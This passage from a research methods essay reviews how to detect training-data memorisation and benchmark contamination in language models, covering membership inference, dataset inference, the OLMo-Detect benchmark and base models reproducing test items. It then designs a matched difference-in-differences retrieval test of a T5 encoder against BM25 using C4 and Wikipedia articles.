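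Comparing an older and a newer version of the same summary removes differences in fame and subject that ordinary matching would leave. But the newer version may contain newer facts, since editors often change a summary in response to events. A model may also have trained on a version from 2020 that contains sentences from both. Its exposure to the two versions would then differ by much less than their dates suggest.

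### Dataset inference

Maini and colleagues propose testing a whole collection at once. A score that is nearly useless for one text can still reveal a difference between large groups. With 1,000 members and 1,000 non-members, the standard error of an AUC near 0.5 is about 0.013, so an AUC of 0.54 would be clear evidence that the groups differ. A retrieval test by date already compares groups, because it uses average recall over many articles instead of classifying each one.

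Dataset inference needs a suspect set, which may have been in the training data, and a validation set of similar texts that certainly were not. It has four steps:

1. Split each set into two halves, A and B.
2. Calculate many membership scores for every text.
3. On the A halves, fit a linear model that learns which scores separate the suspect set from the validation set.
4. Apply this model to the B halves and use a t-test to check whether the two sets differ.

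The second half is necessary because a linear model with many scores can always fit some chance difference in its data. Combining scores also helps because no single one worked across all 20 parts of the Pile. With only 1,000 texts, the method distinguished training texts from held-out texts on every part, with a p-value below 0.1. When Maini and colleagues compared two held-out sets, the p-values were always above 0.5. A perfectly calibrated test would give values below 0.5 about half the time, so this one appears conservative.

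The validation set must differ from the suspect set only in not having been used for training. The linear model will learn any other difference, and a large sample will make that difference highly significant. For Pythia, the Pile's random split provides a suitable validation set. Maini and colleagues suggest that an author with a complaint against a developer use unpublished drafts. Zhang and colleagues reply that a final version is usually more polished and complete than its drafts, so a model may assign it a higher probability without having trained on it.

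Their other objection is that publishing a text changes the rest of the web. Suppose J. K. Rowling had picked the name Harry Potter at random from a list that also contained Leo Osborne, and a developer then removed every excerpt of the books from the training data. The model would still assign a higher probability to the published text than to a version about Leo Osborne, because reviews, fan sites and Wikipedia all mention Harry Potter.

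Zhang and colleagues conclude that membership scores cannot prove that a commercial model trained on a particular text. Such a proof requires the false-positive rate, and therefore knowledge of how the model would have behaved without the text. The counterfactual definition of memorisation also depends on this behaviour, which cannot be determined by comparing other texts in the same model. They accept random markers inserted before publication as one valid alternative.

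### OLMo-Detect

Shi, Xiang and colleagues (2026) tried to remove the known confounds together in *OLMo-Detect*, a benchmark from October 2026. They used OLMo 2, a family of models with fully public training data, and took non-members from the same nine sources as the members, including web pages, scientific papers, computer code and mathematics problems. They discarded any non-member with 20% or more of its 13-word sequences in the training data. The remaining non-members had an average overlap of 5.3%.

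A search procedure chose sets of members with the same number of texts as the non-members, nearly the same word frequencies and almost the same total length. Where dates were available, it also matched their average and spread. For example, the scientific papers in the two groups had average dates of 14 and 15 December 2022.

OLMo 2's developers kept only web pages above a certain quality score, so the benchmark handles quality differently, taking members from just above that threshold and non-members from just below it. This is the regression-discontinuity idea with quality in place of date, so the non-members do not have to be newer.

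A word classifier averaged an AUC of 0.50 on the finished benchmark and stayed within 0.02 of that for every source. Shi and colleagues then tested 18 membership methods on models with 1 to 32 billion parameters. The old zlib score and a far more complicated supervised method both reached the best AUC, 0.68. For pre-training data alone, the best unsupervised method averaged 0.61.

Much of the methods' success comes from mathematics problems written for training or testing. For the more effective methods, the AUC was 0.86 on these problems and 0.59 on everything else. Repetition does not explain the difference. OLMo 2's web pages occurred nine times on average and had an AUC of 0.62, while one of the mathematics sets occurred 1.5 times and had an AUC of 0.74. The type of text can therefore matter more than the number of copies. This is consistent with Hubble, where the same kinds of text appeared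 different numbers of times.

The benchmark may still somewhat overstate how well the methods work, because discarding non-members with familiar phrases leaves unusual texts. When Duan and colleagues applied a strict filter of this kind to the Pile's Wikipedia articles, the loss score's AUC rose from 0.516 to 0.666, although the model's training data was the same. Matching word frequencies afterwards corrects part of this bias, but a language model also responds to word order, which the classifier ignores.

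Shi and colleagues also made a version in which the members were a random sample, matched only in number and length. Some AUCs rose and others fell, by as much as 0.42. On web pages about mathematics, the AUC rose by 0.29 for the plain loss score and fell by 0.31 for the zlib score, although both used the same model and texts. A confound can evidently hide a difference as well as create one, and the direction of its effect can depend on how the researcher adjusts the score.

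### Task scores before and after a cutoff

The same reasoning applies to task scores. Programming contests work well for date-based tests because every problem has a public date and a program can check the answers. If a model solves more problems from before its cutoff than after, it may have memorised published solutions, or the later problems may be harder.

The share of human contestants who solved a problem can serve as a baseline. Contestants usually see a problem for the first time during the contest, so this share measures its difficulty without exposure to the published solution. A researcher can then compare older and newer problems with the same solve rate. This baseline has the same weakness as BM25: it works only if the things that make a problem harder for people also make it harder for the model. Contestants may also become more skilled over the years, in which case a newer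 problem is harder than an older one with the same solve rate.

Another approach is to change old tasks instead of waiting for new ones. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) repeated such a comparison with MaxxBench, which alters the requirements or starting code of 89 programming tasks. DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash solved 75.8% of the original tasks and 62.5% of the altered ones, while Kimi-K3.1-Pro solved 83.8% and 68.0%.

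These drops suggest that both models had adapted to the originals, but an unusual requirement can also make a task harder for a model that has trained on neither version. The comparison includes no such model, so it can't measure the change in difficulty. A model may also do better on familiar tasks because it practised on similar ones, without having trained on the test items.

Statements about hidden rules are more specific evidence. Some tasks in Terminal-Bench, a test of AI agents, have grading rules that the instructions leave out. Kimi-K3.1-Pro stated apparent hidden rules while solving nine of 63 such tasks, and its predecessor Kimi-K3 did so in one, according to an automatic judge. Some cases are less convincing than others. For example, when asked to list its instructions, the model gave the vocal ranges that a hidden test required for a four-part chorale, but it could have guessed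 them because music textbooks give standard ranges for the four voices.

### Test items written out in full

The same November 2026 paper has much stronger evidence from base models, which are pre-trained but not further trained as assistants. The researchers gave each model a few solved examples from a benchmark and one question to answer, then let it continue past the answer. Some models then wrote out further test questions that were not in the input.

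An item counted as a match only if the model reproduced the whole question, any options or context, and the reference answer, ignoring differences in capitals and spacing. For programming problems, a correct solution that differed from the reference answer did not count. The table gives the share of items that four models reproduced from three of the 20 benchmarks.

| Base model | HumanEval (programming) | OpenBookQA (science questions) | GSM8K (school mathematics) |
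|---|---|---|---|
| ERNIE-5.5-Flash | 96.3% | 85.4% | 80.1% |
| MiMo-V2.5 | 73.8% | 0.0% | 4.4% |
| DeepSeek-V4-Flash | 9.1% | 0.0% | 0.8% |
| Hy3-preview | 6.7% | 0.0% | 5.1% |

ERNIE wrote out HumanEval problems in their original order and reproduced the misspelling "examble". This is a more direct sign of memorisation than a gap in performance between old and new items, because it doesn't require newer items for comparison. Difficulty cannot explain it either, since a model might solve an easy problem without having trained on it but would not produce the same wording, solution and spelling mistake.

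All four models reproduced between 12.6% and 14.4% of WinoGrande, whose items come in pairs of nearly identical sentences. A model given one sentence could construct the other, so the researchers did not count these matches as signs of a leak. A share of zero is also weak evidence against a leak, since a model may have memorised an item that the prompt did not bring out.

To estimate how much the leaks affected benchmark results, the researchers marked every reproduced item as wrong. ERNIE's average fell from 85.17 to 68.55, moving it from first to last of the four models, while DeepSeek's fell only from 77.95 to 76.48. This calculation assumes that a model would have failed every leaked item if it hadn't trained on it. ERNIE's HumanEval score fell from 100 to 3.66, but a capable model would surely have solved many of those problems anyway. The 16.6-point drop in ERNIE's average is therefore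 an upper limit on what the detected leaks contributed. Items that the model memorised but did not write out may also have raised its score.

A dual encoder cannot write out text, so this test can only examine the language model it was built from.

### Completing texts that were not in the training data

Zhang and colleagues also consider verbatim output stronger evidence than a low loss, provided the text is long and hard to guess and the prompt does not reveal it. These conditions matter because a model can sometimes complete a text it never trained on.

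Liu (2025), in *What exactly do we mean by "training set inclusion" under language models?*, describes an experiment that measured this by retraining. The researchers trained a language model and collected sequences that it could complete word for word. They then removed those sequences from the corpus and trained a new model from scratch, which could still complete up to 40% of them. When they removed every training sequence that shared any run of five tokens with one of the collected sequences, the retrained model could complete only about 1% of them.

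Much of the 40% probably came from near-copies that the exact search had missed, but other completions needed no copy. The paper on this work, *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025), includes examples such as a list of consecutive dates in December, the numbered parts of a history of film robots, and the letters of the alphabet. Any model that has learned to count or recite the alphabet can continue these.

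*Train Once, Answer All* (2025) repeated the removal experiment during the training of OLMo-2-1B, with 1,000 sequences. Given the first 25 tokens of each sequence, the original model could correctly produce the next 25. Many such sequences in the training data were software licences and other standard text, which exist in many slightly different versions, so deleting one exact wording leaves the others in place.

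Liu and colleagues also deliberately produced the opposite case. They fine-tuned a model on scrambled versions of a new text, such as a sentence about the sprinter Noah Lyles at the Olympics. In some versions they replaced most of the tokens with random ones, and in others they changed capitals at random, which alters how the text divides into tokens. None of the versions shared a run of tokens with the original. After a few training steps, the model could complete the original sentence word for word. Under a definition based on exact overlap, the sentence would not count as training data, even though the model had been trained on its content.

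## How to run a more decisive test

A stronger version of the QUEST test can keep the same materials: Wikipedia articles, queries built from category names, a T5 dual encoder and BM25. It would change how the researcher determines which articles T5 trained on, chooses which articles to compare, and analyses the results.

Even, Berenfeld and colleagues (2026), in *Causal Evaluation of Membership Inference Attacks*, set out what such a comparison has to assume. They treat a document's inclusion in the training data as a treatment, like a drug in a medical trial, and the model's score on the document as the outcome. Let A be 1 if the document was in the data and 0 if not, and let Y(1) and Y(0) be the outcomes with and without it. If nobody assigned the documents at random, the comparison is an observational study, and it needs two conditions:

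$$A\perp\big(Y(0),Y(1)\big)\mid X\qquad\text{and}\qquad 0<P(A=1\mid X)<1$$

X stands for the document's measured features. Unconfoundedness, on the left, means that among documents with the same features, whether a document is in the data is unrelated to how findable it is. Overlap, on the right, means that every kind of document has some chance of being in the data and some chance of being left out.

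A test by date fails the overlap condition if X includes the date, because no article from 2021 can be in C4. The researcher has to assume that the date makes no difference once length, subject and similar features match. The researcher can check this assumption using older articles that are not in C4.

### Check exposure article by article

The first step is to find out which articles were in C4, since a creation date shows only that an article could have been there. *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora* (Dodge, Sap and colleagues, 2021) reports that the April 2019 crawl had 1.1 billion English pages and that C4's filters kept 365 million. One filter drops any page with a word from a list of obscene and otherwise "bad" words. It removed about 30 million pages that had passed all the other filters. A single such word in a plot summary therefore excludes an article about a film or novel.

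Wikipedia is among the 25 websites with the most text in C4, but C4's coverage of it is far from complete. Dodge and colleagues searched C4 for the test sentences of QNLI, a question-answering dataset built from Wikipedia, and found 53.6% of them word for word. Editors may have changed some of the missing sentences before the crawl, and some matches may come from copies on other sites. Even so, much of the older Wikipedia text was probably never in T5's training data. If 53.6% of the older articles were in C4 and training on them raised their recall by five points, average recall for the whole older group would rise by only 2.7 points.

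Researchers can now search C4 directly. *Infini-gram* (2024) describes an index that counts any string in a corpus of more than a trillion tokens, usually in under 20 milliseconds. According to *API Endpoint*, the documentation for infini-gram's public search service, one index covers 364.9 million C4 documents, and the service can return the documents that contain a string. It is better to search for an article's text than for its web address, because other sites may have copied the article. *Dated Data* (Cheng, Marone and colleagues, 2024) found many copies of Wikipedia articles from other sites in a corpus whose developers had excluded wikipedia.org.

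Web pages share so many passages that a simple yes or no is a crude description of exposure, as Meeus and colleagues point out. Xu, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Infini-gram mini*, follow standard practice in using a graded measure to look for benchmark questions in web crawls. The measure takes all the 50-character strings in a text, starting a new one at each word, and calculates the share that occur in the corpus:

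$$\eta=\frac{1}{|S|}\sum_{s\in S}\mathbb{1}\big[\text{count}(s)>0\big]$$

where S is the set of strings. Xu and colleagues call a text clean if η is below 20% and dirty if it is 80% or more. For a retrieval test, articles at 80% or more could form the exposed group and articles below 20% the unexposed group, with the rest left out of the main analysis.

The search should use the April 2019 version of each article, available from Wikipedia's edit history, because text from later edits cannot match. The researcher should also delete any lines that C4's filters would have dropped, such as cast lists. Otherwise, an article that was in C4 could score below 80%. Newer articles need the same search, since editors sometimes build a new article out of an old one. The first 512 tokens of an article contain about 380 strings, so 3,700 articles need about 1.4 million searches. At 20 milliseconds each,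 these would take about eight hours.

The same service can look for facts by counting the places where two strings, such as a novel's title and "Iceland", occur within 100 tokens of each other. A tester can use these counts to distinguish a novel that C4 never connects with Iceland from one whose article is missing from C4 but whose setting another page mentions.

Once exposure is known, the researcher can compare exposed and unexposed articles of the same age. QUEST's 1,727 test queries have about 18,000 correct answers between them. Most are probably older articles, so each group could contain thousands. Temporal drift is no longer a problem, but inclusion was still not random. Crawlers probably reach well-linked pages more often, and the word list affects some subjects more than others, so the comparison still needs matching and a BM25 baseline. It should also leave out articles with fewer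 than five sentences, which have no exposed counterparts because C4's filters exclude them all.

### Stated dates and effective cutoffs

C4 comes from a single crawl, but many later corpora combine crawls from several years with separate copies of Wikipedia, so a corpus's latest date is a poor guide to what the model has seen most. Cheng and colleagues define a model's effective cutoff for a source as the date of the version the model fits best. To estimate it for Wikipedia, they collected monthly versions of 5,000 heavily edited articles from April 2016 to April 2023. They measured each model's perplexity on the first 512 tokens of every version and looked for the month with the lowest average.

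For models trained on the Pile, the lowest month was March 2020, the date of the Wikipedia copy that the corpus includes three times. For the RedPajama models, the lowest point was in mid-2019, although their training data included a Wikipedia copy from March 2023. More than 80% of the Wikipedia documents in that data were versions from before 2023, many of them from web crawls.

A test should record how many times each article appears in the pre-training corpus, not only whether it appears. In a corpus like RedPajama, an article from 2015 might appear many times and one from 2022 only once. Both predate the cutoff, but the model has had many more chances to memorise the older one.

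Exact search misses copies with small changes, so Cheng and colleagues used BM25 to find them. They searched the training corpus with the first 512 words of an article, took the ten best results, and compared each with every monthly version of the article. They counted a result as a copy if less than about a fifth of its characters had to change to match one of those versions. They also found two documents in C4 that differed only in spacing, although C4's developers had tried to remove repeated passages.

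### When the corpus is undisclosed

Many developers of current embedding models do not publish their pre-training data. Tateno (2026) notes in *HAKARI-Bench* that recent models often start from corpora approaching the size of the public web, so nobody can rule out that they include a public benchmark, whatever the developer discloses.

If the embedding model started from a language model with public weights, a researcher can measure that language model's effective cutoff without access to the corpus. Cheng and colleagues got consistent results from as few as 100 articles. But the method gives only one approximate date for Wikipedia as a whole and doesn't show which articles were in the data. The articles they used were also among the most heavily edited, and obscure articles may have entered the corpus at different times or not at all.

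A commercial service that returns only vectors does not allow even this. Only articles published after the model's release are then certain to be unexposed. The researcher can call the older group "probably exposed", but every article in it that was missing from the training data dilutes the effect.

The fine-tuning data need checking as well. Tateno notes that two widely used embedding models, Multilingual E5 and BGE-M3, were trained on data from MIRACL, which pairs queries with Wikipedia paragraphs. An advantage on older Wikipedia articles could come from those pairs rather than from pre-training.

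Private test sets are a partial remedy. RTEB, a retrieval benchmark that Tateno describes, scores models on both public and private datasets. A much higher score on the public ones suggests that the model has trained on them or that its developers have tuned it to them. The private datasets might also be harder, so BM25's scores on both would be useful too, to help check for a difference in difficulty.

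A researcher can create the exposure by writing pages about invented subjects, publishing a random half, waiting for a new embedding model, and comparing its recall on the two halves. This doesn't require any knowledge of the training corpus. Zhang and colleagues show why a random choice makes this kind of test valid. Suppose someone picks one of 1,000 possible markers at random, publishes it on a web page, and later ranks all 1,000 by a measure of a model's familiarity with them. If the model's training did not depend on which marker was published, the chance that this marker ranks in the top ten is at most 10/1,000, or 1%. The drawback of the retrieval test is that a crawler may miss the pages, and a page that appears only once in training may have almost no effect on the model.

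### Choose and match the articles

The older and newer articles should differ least in vocabulary and subject if both groups date from close to the C4 crawl of April 2019. QUEST's copy of Wikipedia dates from June 2022, so the test could use three years on each side of the crawl, with older articles from April 2016 to March 2019 and newer ones from May 2019 to April 2022. A narrower window would reduce the differences further, but it would leave only the most recent of the older articles, which T5 is probably least likely to have memorised.

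Articles also gain text, links and categories as they age. By June 2022, an article from 2017 had existed for five years, and one from 2021 for only one. The researcher can use the edit history to compare articles at the same age. An article created in April 2018 was a year old at the time of the crawl, so the researcher would pair its April 2019 version with the one-year-old version of a newer article.

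Ideally, the articles' subjects should be older than both windows. Wikipedia's editors still add articles about plants named in the nineteenth century and novels from the 1920s. A 2018 article about one long-known orchid and a 2020 article about another should contain few names or events that were new to T5. Other pages in C4 could have described either orchid, so the comparison isolates the effect of the article itself. Films released after the crawl could form a separate group, for which T5 lacks both the article and any other information about the subject.

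For each newer article, the researcher then looks for an older one that answers the same query, or at least a query with the same template and subject area. The two should be close in length and in the number of incoming links they had at the same age. For long-known subjects, they should also be close in the number of C4 pages that mention the subject, not counting copies of the article, because this number measures prominence at the time of pre-training. Dropping a newer article is better than accepting a poor match. A word classifier like the one Meeus and colleagues used can then check whether the vocabulary still separates the two groups.

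QUEST may not have enough newer articles for this. If 5% of its 18,000 test answers are newer, only about 900 are available before matching. The researcher can easily generate more queries from Wikipedia's categories, choosing categories with members from both periods. Valentini and colleagues instead had a language model write queries for their matched paragraphs, partly because documents of the less favoured kind seldom answer any benchmark query. In a test by date, a language model might write more precise queries about older subjects if its training data covered them better. Category queries avoid this problem, but annotators who can't see an article's date should still confirm that its text supports the answer.

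### Prepare the two systems

BM25 and the dual encoder should both receive only the first 512 tokens of each article. Otherwise, BM25 could benefit from the later parts of long articles, which the encoder never receives. Restricting the test to articles with at least 512 tokens would make all the inputs equally long, but it would exclude many newer articles.

None of the test articles should appear in the fine-tuning pairs. Older and newer articles should also be equally common among the right answers in those pairs, so that the encoder doesn't learn to prefer one period. Malaviya and colleagues fine-tuned each of their models in under eight hours on 32 Google TPU cores. That is little enough computation for a researcher to repeat the fine-tuning with five random seeds and see how much the result varies.

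Even and colleagues warn about interference, where including one document changes the outcome for another because both affect the same model. Retrieval adds a second kind, because a query's correct answers can displace each other from the results. Removing the query's other correct answers before ranking each article prevents this second kind, so an older answer that T5 has memorised can't push a newer one out of the top 100.

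The conclusion can depend on the choice of scale, so the two systems should have about the same recall on older articles. The researcher can match them by adjusting the length of BM25's result list on separate validation queries.

### False cutoff dates and other checks

A false cutoff date splits the articles at a point where exposure does not change. For example, if the researcher divides the newer group at November 2020, neither half will contain articles T5 trained on. Memorisation of the articles can't cause a difference-in-differences at that date, so any that appears must come from drift, another confound or chance.

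The time between the groups affects how to interpret the result. Documents in the two three-year windows are about three years apart on average, whereas those in the two halves of one window are only a year and a half apart. Suppose the estimate is six points at the real date and three points at the false one. If drift is steady and produces three points over a year and a half, it would produce six over three years and explain the whole result.

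False dates are better at revealing a large bias than at ruling out a small one. Splitting the 1,840 newer articles in half leaves 920 on each side. At QUEST's recall levels, the test would then have an 80% chance of detecting a bias of about 5.7 points, equivalent to more than 11 points over the full distance. False dates before 2019 can use many more articles, but the number of copies in C4 may vary with an article's age, so some difference there could be due to real memorisation.

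A second encoder, pre-trained on a later corpus, would reveal difficulties that dual encoders share but BM25 does not. The closest match would be another T5, pre-trained on a later crawl with C4's filters. Dodge and colleagues say that running those filters costs thousands of dollars, and the pre-training would cost more. Xu and colleagues' index covers three crawls from early 2025, so a researcher who built the new corpus from one of them could use the index to check that the raw crawl contained the newer articles.

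It also helps to check whether the test can detect memorisation at all. Meeus and colleagues list further training on randomly chosen text as one way to test membership methods, and it would be easy to apply here. The researcher would continue T5's blank-filling training on a random half of the newer articles, going through them several times, then fine-tune the model for retrieval and compare recall on the two halves. Because the split is random, this comparison doesn't need BM25. Language models retain repeated and recently seen text best, so the effect would probably be larger than any left from the original pre-training. If recall is no better on the half used for extra training, the original exposure is unlikely to have helped much.

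### Fix the analysis in advance

The researcher should write down the windows, exposure thresholds, list lengths and scale of measurement before scoring the test articles. Otherwise they could easily pick the combination that gives the clearest result. Points of recall are the easiest scale to interpret, and if the systems start with the same recall, odds should give a result in the same direction.

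The analysis can treat every combination of query, correct article and system as one observation. Let H be 1 if system s places article d in its results for query q, and 0 if it does not:

$$H_{qds}=\alpha+\beta E_s+\gamma O_d+\delta\,(E_s\times O_d)+\lambda X_d+\theta\,(E_s\times X_d)+\varepsilon_{qds}$$

E is 1 for the dual encoder and 0 for BM25. O is 1 for older, exposed articles and 0 for newer ones. The coefficient δ is the difference-in-differences in recall, adjusted for the features X, such as length and links. A logistic regression with the same terms expresses this difference in odds.

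The θ term matters because it lets a feature affect the two systems differently. Adding length with the same effect for both systems would leave δ unchanged, because both rank every article and the shared effect cancels out.

Working with individual articles also avoids the zero-over-zero problem, because a query with no newer answers contributes no newer observations. To match the usual average recall, each observation needs a weight of one divided by the number of answers that query has from the same period. Otherwise, queries with 20 answers would dominate the average.

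Answers to the same query tend to succeed or fail together, so the analysis can't treat them as independent. Resampling by query accounts for this. A program draws queries at random with replacement, keeps all the articles and both systems' results for each, and recalculates δ. After a few thousand repetitions, the middle 95% of the values form a confidence interval. This interval covers uncertainty about the queries, while the repeated fine-tuning runs show uncertainty about the encoder.

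The researcher also has to decide the smallest effect that matters. Five points is a reasonable choice for QUEST, because the T5-Large encoder led T5-Base by only 2.1 points overall, so an effect of five points could change which retriever someone chooses. The researcher can conclude that any effect is too small to matter only if the whole confidence interval lies below five points. A result that is not statistically significant does not show that memorisation is absent.

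### How many articles the test needs

Each combination of system and period is a cell, which gives four cells. If the cells were independent and equally large, the number of documents needed in each would be

$$n=\frac{(1.96+0.84)^2\sum p(1-p)}{\Delta^2}$$

where p is the recall in each cell and Δ is the effect to detect. The value 1.96 corresponds to a two-sided test at the 5% level, and 0.84 gives an 80% chance of detecting the effect if it is real. With QUEST's recalls of 0.183, 0.050, 0.466 and 0.171, the sum is 0.588. An effect of five points then needs about 1,840 documents per cell. Since both systems rank the same articles, this means about 1,840 older and 1,840 newer ones.

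| Difference-in-differences to detect | Documents per cell |
|---|---|
| 2 points | 11,500 |
| 3 points | 5,100 |
| 5 points | 1,840 |
| 8 points | 720 |
| 10 points | 460 |

The calculation leaves out two correlations that have opposite effects on the required sample size. Both systems rank the same articles, so some of the random variation cancels. If the correlation between their hits is 0.3, the sample size required for five points falls to about 1,330. Clustering then raises it by 40%, to about 1,860, if each query has five articles in each period and the correlation between articles of the same query is 0.1. A small pilot would give estimates of both correlations.

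Other design choices also increase the number of documents needed. Giving BM25 a longer list brings its recall closer to 0.5, where hits vary most. If both systems found 39% of the older articles and 20% of the newer ones, detecting a five-point effect would take about 2,500 documents per cell before allowing for pairing and clustering. Relying on dates instead of checking exposure requires many more documents. If only 53.6% of the older articles were in C4, the five-point effect would shrink to 2.7 points and the number of documents needed would rise from 1,840 to about 6,400.

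### What each pattern of results would mean

In the table below, "falls further" means the T5 encoder's drop on newer articles exceeds the other system's by at least five points, with a confidence interval that excludes zero. "Missing older articles" are pre-crawl articles that are not in C4. "Deliberate exposure" is the extra training on a random half of the newer articles.

| Pattern of results | What it would mean |
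|---|---|
| T5 falls further than BM25 and the second encoder, false dates show no effect, and missing older articles do as badly as newer ones | T5 has memorised something about individual articles that helps it find them. |
| T5 falls further than both, but missing older articles do as well as those in C4 | T5 benefits from other text about the same subjects or period, not from the articles themselves. |
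| T5 falls further than BM25, but the second encoder falls as far as T5 | Dual encoders find the newer articles harder for a reason other than exposure, such as a preference for prominent subjects. |
| T5 falls further than BM25 at the real date, and false dates show effects of a size to match | Gradual drift is the likely cause. |
| T5 falls about as far as BM25, the whole interval is below five points, and deliberate exposure raises recall | The test can detect memorisation, and any effect of the original pre-training is probably too small to matter for these articles. |
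| T5 falls about as far as BM25, and deliberate exposure does not raise recall | Training on an article's plain text probably does little to help this encoder find it. |
| BM25 falls further than T5 | The matching has left a difference that mainly affects word matching, and it could be hiding memorisation. |
| The interval includes both zero and five points | The test has too few articles to decide. |
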